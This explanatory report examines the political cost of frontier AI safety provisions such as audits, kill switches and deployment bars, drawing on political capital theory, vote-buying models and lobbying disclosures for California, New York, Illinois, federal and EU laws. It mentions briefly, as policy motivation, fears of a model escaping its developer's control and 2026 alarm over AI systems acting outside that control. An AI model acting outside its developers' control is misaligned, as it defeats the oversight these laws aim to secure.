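# The Political Cost of AI Safety Rules: What the Evidence Shows

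## What political capital is and how a cost could be measured

Advocates pushed for California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems to require an independent audit of each large developer's safety practices, but the requirement was dropped before the bill became law. New York's law lost the same requirement, while Illinois legislators passed a very similar bill in 2026 that kept it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

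People who draft and lobby for such laws tend to explain these losses by saying that a provision "costs political capital". They mean that politicians have a limited stock of votes, goodwill, attention and credibility, and that a demanding clause uses some of it up. These laws put duties on companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Lawmakers usually identify these models with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Critics of an earlier California bill objected that a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine models and miss small, efficient ones with worrying abilities, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts. Supporters want the duties because they fear rare but very large harms, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The US federal government has been more concerned about slowing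 AI development and has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The political cost of the audit clause may well have been too high in California and New York but acceptable in Illinois. That is the natural explanation of what happened, but it means little until someone specifies what that cost consists of and how to detect it.

### What scholars mean by the term

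The academic use of "political capital" goes back mostly to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who extended the idea of capital from money to other resources that give people power, such as education and connections. He saw political capital as a kind of credit, "founded on credence or belief and recognition", so politicians have it only as long as other people believe they do. *Assessing the Authority of Political Office-Holders* (Bennister, 't Hart and Worthy, 2014) adds that keeping this credit takes constant work, because any discredit reduces it. Political capital also depends on relationships, which the paper compares to the novelist Tom Wolfe's "favor bank", where people do each other favours without an immediate return and save them up for later.

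Bourdieu never defined political capital. In *¿Qué es el capital político?* (2024), the Chilean sociologist Alfredo Joignant starts from this gap and describes political capital as a set of resources that people use in politics, whose value is relative and unstable. Technocratic credentials may take a politician to the top in one period and be worth little in the next. Organisations can also hold capital and lend it, as a party does to a candidate or the National Rifle Association does with an endorsement.

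Joignant argues that politics, unlike an economy, has no prices. Opinion polls are somewhat like a way of valuing politicians, but nobody can exchange ten points of approval for a committee vote at a known rate. Scholars who write about the "exchange rate" between kinds of capital assume a metric that does not exist. The capital metaphor therefore lacks the unit of measurement that a claim about political cost would need.

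Kimberly Casey observed in *Defining Political Capital* (2008) that most people who use the term "political capital" assume everyone understands it and leave readers to work out its meaning from the context. Casey defines it as the combination of other kinds of capital for a political purpose, and names seven: institutional, human, social, economic, cultural, symbolic and moral. In an index based on this definition, an analyst scores an election candidate from +2 to −2 on items such as party support, name recognition, experience and personal wealth, then adds up the scores.

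Casey acknowledges that single measures of political capital fall short. If campaign money measured it, the better-funded candidate would always win, and that doesn't happen. George W. Bush claimed capital from his 51 to 48 percent victory in 2004 but still failed to get parts of his agenda through, which Casey suggests may reflect a shortage of some other kind of capital. That may be right, but with seven kinds available, an analyst can always find one that was missing after a bill fails. Saying that the bill failed because its sponsor lacked capital then comes close to repeating that the bill failed. A useful measure of cost has to be based on something other than the outcome it is meant to explain.

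### The Leadership Capital Index

Bennister and colleagues went further than Casey in applying a measure to real cases. Their Leadership Capital Index covers a party leader's authority under three headings: skills, such as vision and communication; relations, the loyalties a leader can call on; and reputation, the story observers tell about the leader's record. These headings contain ten indicators, each scored from 1 to 5, for a total out of 50. Five are based on polls, vote counts and dates (such as public trust and time in office), and five on expert judgement (such as effectiveness in parliament). The bands run from "depleted capital" at 10 or below to "exceptional capital" above 40. Since every indicator scores at least 1, only a leader with the lowest score on all ten falls in the bottom band. *‘Politically weakened’ or ‘muddling through’* (2025) used the same labels to rate New Zealand's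 two main party leaders.

Their worked example is Tony Blair's second term as British prime minister. Blair scores 41 in June 2001, 28 in June 2003 and 30 in May 2005. They attribute most of the fall to the Iraq war, which damaged public trust, provoked rebellions in Parliament and strengthened Blair's rival Gordon Brown. The scores need care, because ten of the 28 points in 2003 come from time in office and from the margin of a 1994 party leadership election, which they call increasingly irrelevant. Bennister, 't Hart and Worthy (2017), in *Conclusions*, report complaints from some later users that constants like these limit how far the score can fall. They also leave the weighting of the indicators open, and say that an instrument designed around prime ministers in Westminster-style parliaments doesn't fully suit other offices. One contributor did score a US governor, California's Jerry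 Brown. That is the application closest to state AI bills, which a governor can sign or veto.

Blair's thirteen-point drop is about as close as the index comes to measuring the political cost of a policy, but it reflects everything that happened between two dates, including Brown's refusal to let Britain join the euro. Few policies are as large as a war. The trust indicator changes only when public trust crosses a boundary between bands twenty points wide, and a clause about safety reports will not cause that. More basically, the index estimates how much political capital a leader has, not how much a policy would take away. Knowing that a governor stands at 35 does not tell us whether an audit clause would lower that score by one point or five.

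The index does help in one way, because a leader's stock of capital affects which provisions ever come up for a vote. A post by the index's creators on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, quotes Blair's admission that he tended to "hoard" capital in the early years and reformed in line with public opinion. A politician who hoards capital will never introduce the most contentious clauses, so they leave no lobbying record, deleted text or lost vote. Evidence from bills that were introduced therefore probably understates the political cost of the most contentious ideas.

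### The cost of a provision

A narrower definition avoids having to measure anyone's total stock. Call the bill in which a provision travels its carrier bill, since the provision can drag it down. Let P₀ be the chance that the carrier bill becomes law without the provision, P₁ the chance that it becomes law with it, and K whatever the backers give up or suffer to narrow the gap between the two. Then:

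political cost = (P₀ − P₁) + K

Suppose a frontier AI bill has a 60 percent chance of passing without an audit clause, and a 40 percent chance with one if its backers do nothing more. The backers drop a penalty they had wanted, spend two extra weeks in committee and call in favours from three wavering legislators, and the bill's chance with the clause rises to 52 percent. The political cost of the clause is now 8 percentage points, plus the penalty, the two weeks and the three favours. Adding the penalty, weeks and favours to the original 20-point gap would count the same loss twice, because they have already closed 12 of those 20 points.

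Knowing this helps a backer decide whether to keep the clause. Ignoring K, a backer whose law has a 52 percent chance of passing with the audit and a 60 percent chance without it should keep the audit if it makes the law at least 15 percent more valuable (60 divided by 52). If the chance with the audit were 40 percent, the audit would have to make the law at least 50 percent more valuable.

The plus sign in the formula is not literal, because favours and percentage points can't be added. In principle, an analyst could convert K into percentage points by estimating how much the same favours would have improved another bill's chances. Nobody keeps records of that, so in practice K has to stay a list. The probabilities are also hard to measure, because a bill passes or fails once, with one text, and no one observes what would have happened to the other version. Every kind of evidence on political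 cost is an indirect attempt to make that comparison.

The gap can also be negative. In a September 2026 letter to the leaders of the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen allied organisations described binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and the survival of additional state rules as the minimum they expected of a federal law (ARI, 2026). If groups like these would abandon a bill without audits, removing them lowers the bill's chances on that side even as it calms opponents on the other.

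The political cost of a provision also depends on what else is in the bill. A bipartisan draft in the US House in June 2026 combined twice-yearly audits of the largest developers with a three-year freeze on state AI laws, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). They were very likely reacting to the freeze, so their rejection is a poor measure of the political cost of audits.

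The political cost of a rule also changes with events, so any figure for it needs a date and a place. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" requirement in 2024, then in September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems acting outside their developers' control, ordered state agencies to draft safety rules that revive the idea. The idea had become politically easier to support, but it was still not law. *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the order only asks experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits.

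### Who pays, and in what

K includes several kinds of political cost. Money faced is what opponents spend against the bill on lobbyists, advertising and elections, often through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The bill's backers don't spend this money themselves, but it becomes a cost to them when they have to match it or when it sways a legislator. Conceded text is wording that the backers drop or weaken between two versions of a law to win agreement. Votes and time are scarce because the legislative calendar is limited and a member who casts an awkward vote for one bill may refuse to do so for the next. Goodwill is the favour bank described earlier. Seats are the most extreme cost, lost when a sponsor or a colleague is voted out over the issue.

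These costs fall on different people. The sponsor gives up time and goodwill, and could conceivably lose a seat. The sponsor's party can lose votes on the floor and in marginal districts. Advocacy groups spend money and risk their credibility, because an organisation that endorses less than what it has called a "minimum" will find its next minimum harder to defend. Firms that back a bill, as OpenAI did when it endorsed the common approach of the three state laws, risk friction with competitors and with officials who dislike the rules. A clause that costs an advocacy group nothing to demand may cost the sponsor a great deal, which is one reason to be wary when either of them estimates the cost for everyone.

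### What political cost is not

Compliance cost is what companies spend on the staff, tests and paperwork that a rule requires. It affects political cost, since a firm has more reason to lobby when compliance is expensive, but a rule with a low compliance cost can still have a high political cost. Liability for catastrophic harm costs a developer little in an ordinary year, but the Carnegie Endowment finds that state legislators moved away from liability and towards transparency partly because of the controversy over California's 2024 bill. A firm may also accept a compliance cost to get something else, such as one set of rules in place of fifty.

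A measure's unpopularity is also separate from its chance of becoming law. Pollsters record which side people take on a measure and, less reliably, its salience, meaning how much the issue weighs with them when they vote. New York's legislature voted almost unanimously in 2026 to make AI platforms warn users that their answers might be wrong, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Trade groups representing firms such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill and warned of constitutional problems, which Hochul gave as a reason for her veto. Outsiders can't tell whether the lobbying or the legal concern led to the veto, but a forecast based on the legislature's vote would have put the bill's passage into law close to certain. For this reason, "becomes law" in the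 formula includes the signature.

### The provisions compared

The provisions that recur in frontier AI bills, in rough order from disclosure to prohibition, are these:

- Safety plans and reports: the developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks, and what its tests found. A law that stops there, without a standard to meet, is a transparency requirement.
- Incident reporting: the developer tells an authority when something dangerous has happened.
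- Whistleblower protection: the developer may not punish employees who report dangers.
- Public compute: the state funds computing power for researchers and smaller companies.
- Third-party audits: an outside body checks the developer's safety practice.
- Pre-release testing: someone tests a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it.
- Shutdown capability: the developer keeps the means to switch a model off, the "kill switch".
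- Customer checks by compute sellers: cloud companies verify who is buying enough computing power to train a frontier model.
- Liability and penalties: the developer pays damages for harm, or fines for breaking the rules.
- A new regulator: a public office dedicated to AI. New York's made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.
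- Licensing: the developer needs a permit before it trains or releases a model.
- Deployment bars and pauses: the law forbids the release of a model judged too dangerous, lets an authority block it, or halts development for a time.

### The main laws and bills

- The EU AI Act (2024) is the European Union's general law on AI. Its final text came out of a trilogue, the closed negotiation between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission.
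- California's SB 1047 (2024) combined safety duties with liability. Newsom vetoed it as too broad, according to the industry association CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025).
- California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is its successor. It covers "catastrophic risk", which means serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, as The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises it.
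- New York's RAISE Act, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, made New York and California the first states with transparency duties for frontier developers, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, note.
- Illinois's SB 315 (2026) adds the audits, and an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Michigan and Massachusetts have had similar bills before their legislatures.
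- The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, came from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its freeze on state laws is an example of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law; Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered its release.
- A Senate draft of September 2026 would put a duty of care on AI firms, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

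## What theory predicts about the price of a provision

Theories of lawmaking mostly predict that a provision's price, meaning its political cost, rises with its severity, as most people would guess. A power to block a model should therefore have a higher price than a duty to publish safety plans. The theories disagree about who sets the price and what form it takes, which matters to anyone trying to observe it.

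### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. Suppose a hypothetical rule costs five AI developers $20 million each and is worth 50 cents to each of 300 million people. In total, the public gains $150 million and the firms lose $100 million. Each firm will still pay for lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator over 50 cents. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, describes clean air regulation in similar terms.

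It is even harder to organise support for a frontier AI rule, because its benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. European privacy law has a similar problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Frey and Presidente's estimate that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent. The privacy gained doesn't appear in company accounts, so firms lobby against the cost without anyone lobbying for the benefit.

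The political scientist James Q. Wilson allowed for more than one pattern. He thought the theory that industries capture their regulators was misguided and sent students into government agencies to test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, a page on the 1980 book he edited. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) gives an example of each combination:

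| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| **Costs dispersed** | Client politics (rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Frontier AI rules fit best under what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers pay and everyone benefits a little. The name refers to the political entrepreneur who has to organise people who would not organise themselves. The Carnegie Endowment explains that advocates of regulating models, as opposed to uses of AI, see it as a merit that their approach puts the compliance burden on developers rather than users. In Wilson's scheme, the same feature raises the political cost because it gives a few rich firms a reason to fight.

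A transparency requirement should then meet little opposition, because it affects few firms and their compliance costs are small. A deployment bar should meet very strong opposition, since it could block a product that a firm has already paid to build. An audit duty falls somewhere between them. It also creates a market for auditors, who gain a concentrated stake in keeping it, but they have most reason to lobby once the duty exists, which is too late to help it pass.

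The R Street Institute, a US think tank, applies the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory to AI safety. In this theory, firms and public interest groups can back the same rule for different reasons, and incumbents can gain from it. A large developer may support a provision that burdens its smaller rivals more, which lowers the provision's political price. OpenAI's endorsement of the state laws may be an example, or the company may only want uniform rules.

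The textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* criticises Wilson's table because politicians themselves shape who bears the costs and who benefits. For example, a sponsor who raises the compute threshold exempts firms that might otherwise lobby. The chapter instead sorts issues by which side has organised. It says that proposals usually fail when only the opponents have organised, and that the remedy is to organise the supporters, as Representative Henry Waxman did with people with rare diseases before Congress subsidised drugs for them. These claims rest on observation and common sense, and the chapter gives no hard data on the odds. AI safety groups have organised to some extent, as their joint letter to Senate leaders shows, so the fight over frontier rules may be moving towards interest group politics.

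The price also changes over time. Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that an industry gains political power as it grows, so regulating it becomes harder each year that lawmakers wait to learn what the right rules are. Revenue growth doesn't translate directly into power, which also depends on how many votes the industry can deliver, where those votes are, and whether the public likes it. Events can also lower the price, as they did when the "kill switch" idea revived in California.

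### Buying votes in a legislature of nine

Wilson's table has no numbers, but the model in *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) yields a price. Two sides compete for legislators' votes by making offers. For AI bills, these offers can be read as favours and concessions as well as money. The side that wants change makes its offers first. The defenders of existing law see them and respond, spending up to what a win is worth to them.

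Suppose five of nine legislators make a majority and opponents will spend up to 20 units to stop an audit clause. If the sponsor wins over only five members, the opponents need to turn just one, so the sponsor must offer each member 20 (strictly, slightly more), or 100 in total. With six supporters, the opponents have to turn two, so 10 each is enough and the total falls to 60. If each member also dislikes the clause by an amount d, the sponsor has to make up for that too, and a coalition of n members costs n × (20 ÷ (n − 4) + d).

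| Coalition | Members opponents must turn | Cost if members are neutral (d = 0) | Cost if members are reluctant (d = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 6 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 7 | 3 | 47 | 117 |
| 8 | 4 | 40 | 120 |
| 9 | 5 | 36 | 126 |

The cheapest coalition to buy includes every member when members are neutral, but only seven when they are reluctant. A lopsided vote for an AI bill is therefore poor evidence that the bill was cheap to pass, because its sponsor may have paid for extra votes to protect the bill from a late attempt to defeat it.

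Suppose the sponsor has 50 units, and the opponents would spend 2 to stop a transparency requirement, 20 to stop an audit duty and 200 to stop a deployment bar. If members are neutral, the cheapest coalitions for these provisions cost the sponsor 3.6, 36 and 360. The sponsor gets the transparency requirement and the audit duty, and never proposes the deployment bar. If each member dislikes audits by 10 units, the coalition for the audit duty costs 117, and the sponsor gives that up too.

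The opponents spend nothing in any of these cases, because they face either a coalition they can't afford to break or no offers at all. An analyst who used lobbying spending as the price would record zero for a clause the opponents would have paid 200 to stop.

In Fehrler and Schneider's *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (2019), people played the two lobbies while a computer cast the legislators' votes. The players bought oversized majorities, and the size of those majorities mostly changed with the opponents' stake and the legislators' preferences as the model predicts. But the number and size of the offers often differed from its predictions. In two games with three legislators, the first mover should always have won, but won 83 percent of the time in one and 74 percent in the other. The economists Grossman and Helpman have criticised the model's fixed order of moves, since nothing stops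 both lobbies from approaching a legislator at once. When Fehrler and Schneider let both sides move together, the model's predictions became less accurate. The model is better at predicting whether a price will rise or fall than how large it will be.

### Lobbying as help for allies

Campaign contributions look far too small to be the price of a policy. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) asked why there is so little money in US politics given what is at stake, and concluded that contributions are mainly a form of political participation. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, cite an estimate that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill with only $180 in extra contributions, a price at which they note that readers of political science journals could occasionally afford a vote.

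Hall and Deardorff instead start from legislators' shortage of time. A legislator who wants to influence a bill needs analysis, draft amendments, speeches and a count of likely votes, but has too few staff to do it all. Lobbyists supply this work to legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff compare it to a matching grant, because the legislator has to put in effort to use it and takes that effort away from other issues. Their theory explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, which is puzzling if lobbying is vote buying. *On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder 1991), by contrast, predicts that the largest payments go to members who slightly oppose a proposal.

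Some models predict that lobbyists will target undecided members only when the member's preference is weak, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. These conditions rarely occur together. Most of the pressure on a clause would therefore occur in committee and in private, and studies that measure lobbying's effect through recorded votes would underestimate it.

A transparency requirement needs little drafting, so it gives both sides few details to work on. An audit duty needs far more, because the text must say who may audit, against what standard, and who sees the report. An advocacy group that supplies a finished text can lower the provision's price without campaign contributions, but the developers' allies can use the same details to propose exceptions and ask for delay. Those allies would probably work hardest against a deployment bar, and a close public vote on one would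 also draw lobbyists to undecided members.

Such help appears to be common in California. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) finds that 40 percent of bills introduced there between 1993 and 2014, and over 60 percent of those enacted, listed an outside sponsor. Sponsored bills were also more likely to pass than similar bills without a sponsor, although groups may still pick bills that are likely to succeed.

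### Veto players

Some participants matter far more than others because policy cannot change without their agreement. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) calls these people or bodies veto players. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as each becomes more united internally, since a united party has no dissenting members to win over.

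Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill needs four independent approvals, each 90 percent likely. Its chance of becoming law is about 66 percent. If an audit clause cuts the governor's likelihood of approval to 45 percent and leaves the other three unchanged, the bill's chance falls to about 33 percent. Unless the legislature has the votes to override a veto, the governor's reaction to the clause is enough to halve the bill's chance.

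In the EU, a law normally needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population. Four states with more than 35 percent can block it. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more state to block the AI Act when they resisted binding rules for general AI models late in the negotiations.

A transparency requirement should get past most veto players, because few have a strong reason to object. How hard it is to pass an audit duty should depend on the views of one or two people in each place, which may be why the same clause failed in two states and passed in a third. A deployment bar is likely to meet an objection from at least one veto player almost anywhere. But these predictions require knowing the players' preferences in advance. It would be circular to infer Governor Newsom's preferences from his veto and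 then use them to explain the veto.

### Why an observed price can mislead

Sponsors who conserve political capital leave out the clauses they expect to lose. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* compares this to a baseball pitcher who throws each batter the pitch that batter handles worst. The pitcher's record will show no link between the type of pitch and strikeouts, even though the choice of pitch matters a great deal.

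Opponents have reason to exaggerate threats. The chapter advises them to stoke fear of change and to call for more study until public attention fades, and it notes that frightening one person who controls one stage of the legislative process is enough to block a bill. A developer loses nothing by threatening to withdraw a model from a state. Hall and Deardorff point out that lying can ruin a lobbyist, but this risk probably discourages false statements of fact more than gloomy forecasts, which nobody can check before the vote.

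Sponsors may also put a clause into a bill to trade it away. Deleting the clause then looks like a sacrifice, even though the sponsor never expected to keep it. Testimony is often the only evidence of that intention, and a sponsor who has lost a clause has a motive to describe the defeat as a planned trade.

The rest of a bill can also distort how many votes a clause appears to lose, as the freeze on state laws did for audits in the House draft. In a hypothetical chamber of nine members, a basic reporting bill has eight votes. An audit clause would lose two of those votes, and a liability clause would lose a different two.

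| Bill | Votes without audits | Votes with audits |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | 8 | 6 (passes) |
| Reporting and liability | 6 | 4 (fails) |

The first bill passes with or without audits, so they seem to make no difference, while in the second they seem to defeat the whole bill. Yet the audit clause loses the same two members' votes in both. If the sponsor of the second bill deletes the audits, it passes by six votes to three, and observers conclude that audits lost too many votes. Deleting liability would have produced the same result, and observers would have said the same about liability. A count of the members who object to a particular clause is therefore better evidence of how much support it loses than whether the bill passes, though few legislatures record one.

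### Cheap provisions and empty ones

A provision may also pass easily because it requires little change. The first check is to compare it with what developers did before the law. If they already published safety plans, a duty to publish them changes nothing at first. It may still matter later, when competition gives a firm a reason to publish less and an authority can object. That depends on whether the law names an authority, sets a penalty and specifies what a plan must contain.

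The clause's history before the vote also helps in estimating its price. If developers read the bill, fought other parts of it and left this clause alone, its price was probably low. If a sponsor buried the clause in a long bill that nobody read closely, its price remains unknown until developers notice it. If the clause lost its deadline and penalty before the vote, those concessions were part of its price, even if the final vote was unanimous.

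The clearest evidence of whether a clause binds developers comes after enactment. If they hire compliance staff, ask for exemptions, sue or delay a release because of the clause, it binds them. If none of them does so over several years and no authority finds a breach, it matters whether anyone checked for compliance. A clause that nobody enforces, and that no developer changed its behaviour to meet, was probably empty.

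## Lobbying records and share prices

The money a bill's opponents spend is the best-documented part of its political cost. Companies have to report what they spend on lobbying in Washington, in many US states and in Brussels, and economists have tried to use such reports to estimate how much lobbying changes a bill's chances of passing. Share prices are a second source of evidence, because investors sell a company's shares when they expect a rule to hurt it.

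### What lobbyists have to disclose

Since 1995, federal law has required organisations that lobby above a small threshold to file reports, which became quarterly after an amendment in 2007. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, lists their contents: the lobbyists' names and earlier government jobs, the client, one total for income or spending, general issue areas, specific issues with bill numbers, and the chambers and agencies contacted. Filers don't have to divide the total between bills or state whether they support a bill, so Kang had to infer each company's position from its line of business, its letters to Congress and its website.

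The other main systems have the same two gaps:

| System | Frequency | Money | Subject | Position on a bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Quarterly | One total per filer | Issue areas and bill numbers | Not required |
| California | Quarterly | Totals by type of payment | Bills lobbied on | Not required |
| New York | Every two months for lobbyists, twice a year for clients | Totals per client | Bills lobbied on | Not required |
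| EU Transparency Register | Yearly | A budget within a band | Main EU laws of interest | Not required |

California lobbying reports list what a company lobbied on each quarter but not the position it took, so companies that opposed SB 1047, wanted it amended or supported it would all make the same entry. To learn a company's position, an analyst has to read letters to legislators or the committee staff's analyses, which list registered supporters and opponents. Most of these documents give a position on the bill as a whole. Letters that discuss individual clauses are the most useful for estimating a provision's financial effect, but no rule requires companies to write them.

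The tech sector's EU lobbying budgets rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of corporate lobbying. These figures cover all the sector's EU lobbying, not only its lobbying on the AI Act.

The EU's published meetings are more informative than quarterly spending totals, because each has a date and a subject and can be matched more closely to a particular proposal. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Members of the European Parliament registered 277, including 185 with industry. Meetings peaked at 67 in March 2023, the month the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

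These counts still miss a lot of lobbying. The investigators included a meeting only if its title or related file mentioned AI, so a general conversation with a technology company would not be counted. Members of the Parliament, unlike the Commission, don't have to release minutes on request. The counts also don't cover national governments, which the French developer Mistral lobbied as well.

Corporate Europe Observatory used a freedom of information request to the Swedish government to obtain position papers in which Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts from the rules on foundation models, which are models that developers can adapt to many uses. Meta sent member states a 134-page table that set its own wording beside each EU institution's. Documents like these show which clause a company wanted to change and how.

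The closest US equivalent is public comments on federal agencies' proposals. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI dockets, in which companies, universities and civil society groups explain what they want and why. An analyst could sort these arguments by provision, although the dockets concern agency rules and requests for information rather than bills.

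### The Washington totals

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). They received $37.2 million of that in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying spending reached new highs in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). But AI-related work includes lobbying on chip exports, copyright and government contracts as well as safety rules. Filers also report one total, so nobody can isolate the AI share of a fee that covers several subjects, and the $130 million very likely includes some money for work unrelated to AI.

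The table below gives the lobbying spending of five large companies in millions of dollars. The first-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight (2026) and the second-quarter figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). For the third quarter, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) covers Meta, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a combined figure for three of the others.

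| Company | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | – |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | – |
| Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.5 |

By POGO's count, the three AI companies increased their spending by 23 percent in one quarter, not the 70 percent that the last row suggests. POGO's percentage implies second-quarter spending of about $6.1 million, while Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. Figures for Google also differ: Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts Google's second-quarter spending at $3.57 million, while Issue One gives $5.3 million for Alphabet, its parent company. Comparing quarters from different trackers can therefore show growth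 that didn't happen.

Meta's spending is some evidence against the idea that lobbying budgets follow frontier bills. The company spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026. In between, Illinois passed its audit law and members of both chambers of Congress drafted frontier bills. Meta either paid for any lobbying on those measures from its existing budget or spent very little on it.

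### How much went on frontier rules

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. According to Axios, the company's filing covered export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, military procurement, an Energy Department programme called the Genesis Mission, and AI in health care, among other topics. Its spending on frontier rules could therefore be anywhere from close to nothing to the full $1.97 million. OpenAI's topics for the same quarter were copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, but not frontier rules, although the company has taken public positions on them.

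For the five companies in the table, the ceiling for that quarter is $15.7 million.

Looking at changes over time doesn't narrow the range much. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million a year later. The number of frontier bills was growing, but two disputes with the government could account for the whole increase. In early 2026 the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, and its filing lists procurement and "acceptable use policy" as topics, as Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports. In the second quarter, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company.

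Counting Anthropic's money as opposition would also be a mistake. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that the company is pressing Congress for new "guardrails" on the industry and has given $40 million to a super PAC. POGO notes that companies' stances vary and that some favour more oversight, though it also quotes an advocate who says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Treating both OpenAI and Anthropic as opponents of frontier rules gives $3.2 million of opposition spending for the second quarter. Moving Anthropic to the other side puts supporters ahead by almost $0.8 million, and OpenAI may not belong with the opponents either, since it endorsed the approach of the three state laws.

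A company can also favour regulation without favouring every clause. Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that hold back its competitors. A company with that motive might support audits, which it can afford, and fight a deployment bar that could stop its own next model. Its filings would look the same whether it was supporting the audits or fighting the bar.

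### What lobbying did to energy provisions

Lobbying filings don't show spending on individual provisions, so Kang built a model to infer it. The study covers every policy aimed at energy companies in the US Congress of 2007–08. Kang split the bills into sections and matched sections with similar wording across bills, which gave 538 policies in 445 bills. These policies are provisions in the sense used for AI bills. They have to be followed separately because a policy can fail in one bill and pass in another. For example, a tax credit for solar power first appeared in an energy bill that failed, then became law as part of the financial rescue bill of 2008.

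Congress enacted 45 of the 538. The raw figures are odd at first sight:

| Who lobbied | Provisions | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78 | 0% |
| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% |
| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% |
| Both sides | 167 | 13.8% |

Provisions that drew lobbying from both sides did better than those that drew only support. Opposition surely doesn't help a provision, but companies prefer to spend money where there is a real chance of a result, so heavy lobbying is partly a sign that a provision could still pass. A surge of lobbying against an AI bill therefore isn't reliable evidence that the bill is in trouble.

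Kang's model treats lobbying as a contest. Each provision has some chance π of passing if nobody lobbies. Four industry coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, renewables) decide whether to pay a fixed cost to enter the contest, and then how much to spend. The chance of passing after that is:

p = (π + F) / (1 + F + A)

F stands for the supporters' effort and A for the opponents'. Kang calculates each side's effort by raising each of its coalitions' spending to the power 0.29, adding up the results and multiplying the total by a factor for how effective that side is. Because the power is below 1, each extra dollar a coalition spends adds less than the one before.

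The last step is to assume that each coalition spends until one more dollar would bring it exactly one more dollar of expected gain. Under this assumption, the records of who lobbied on what, the coalitions' total budgets and the list of enacted provisions are enough to estimate both how effective the spending is and how much the provisions were worth.

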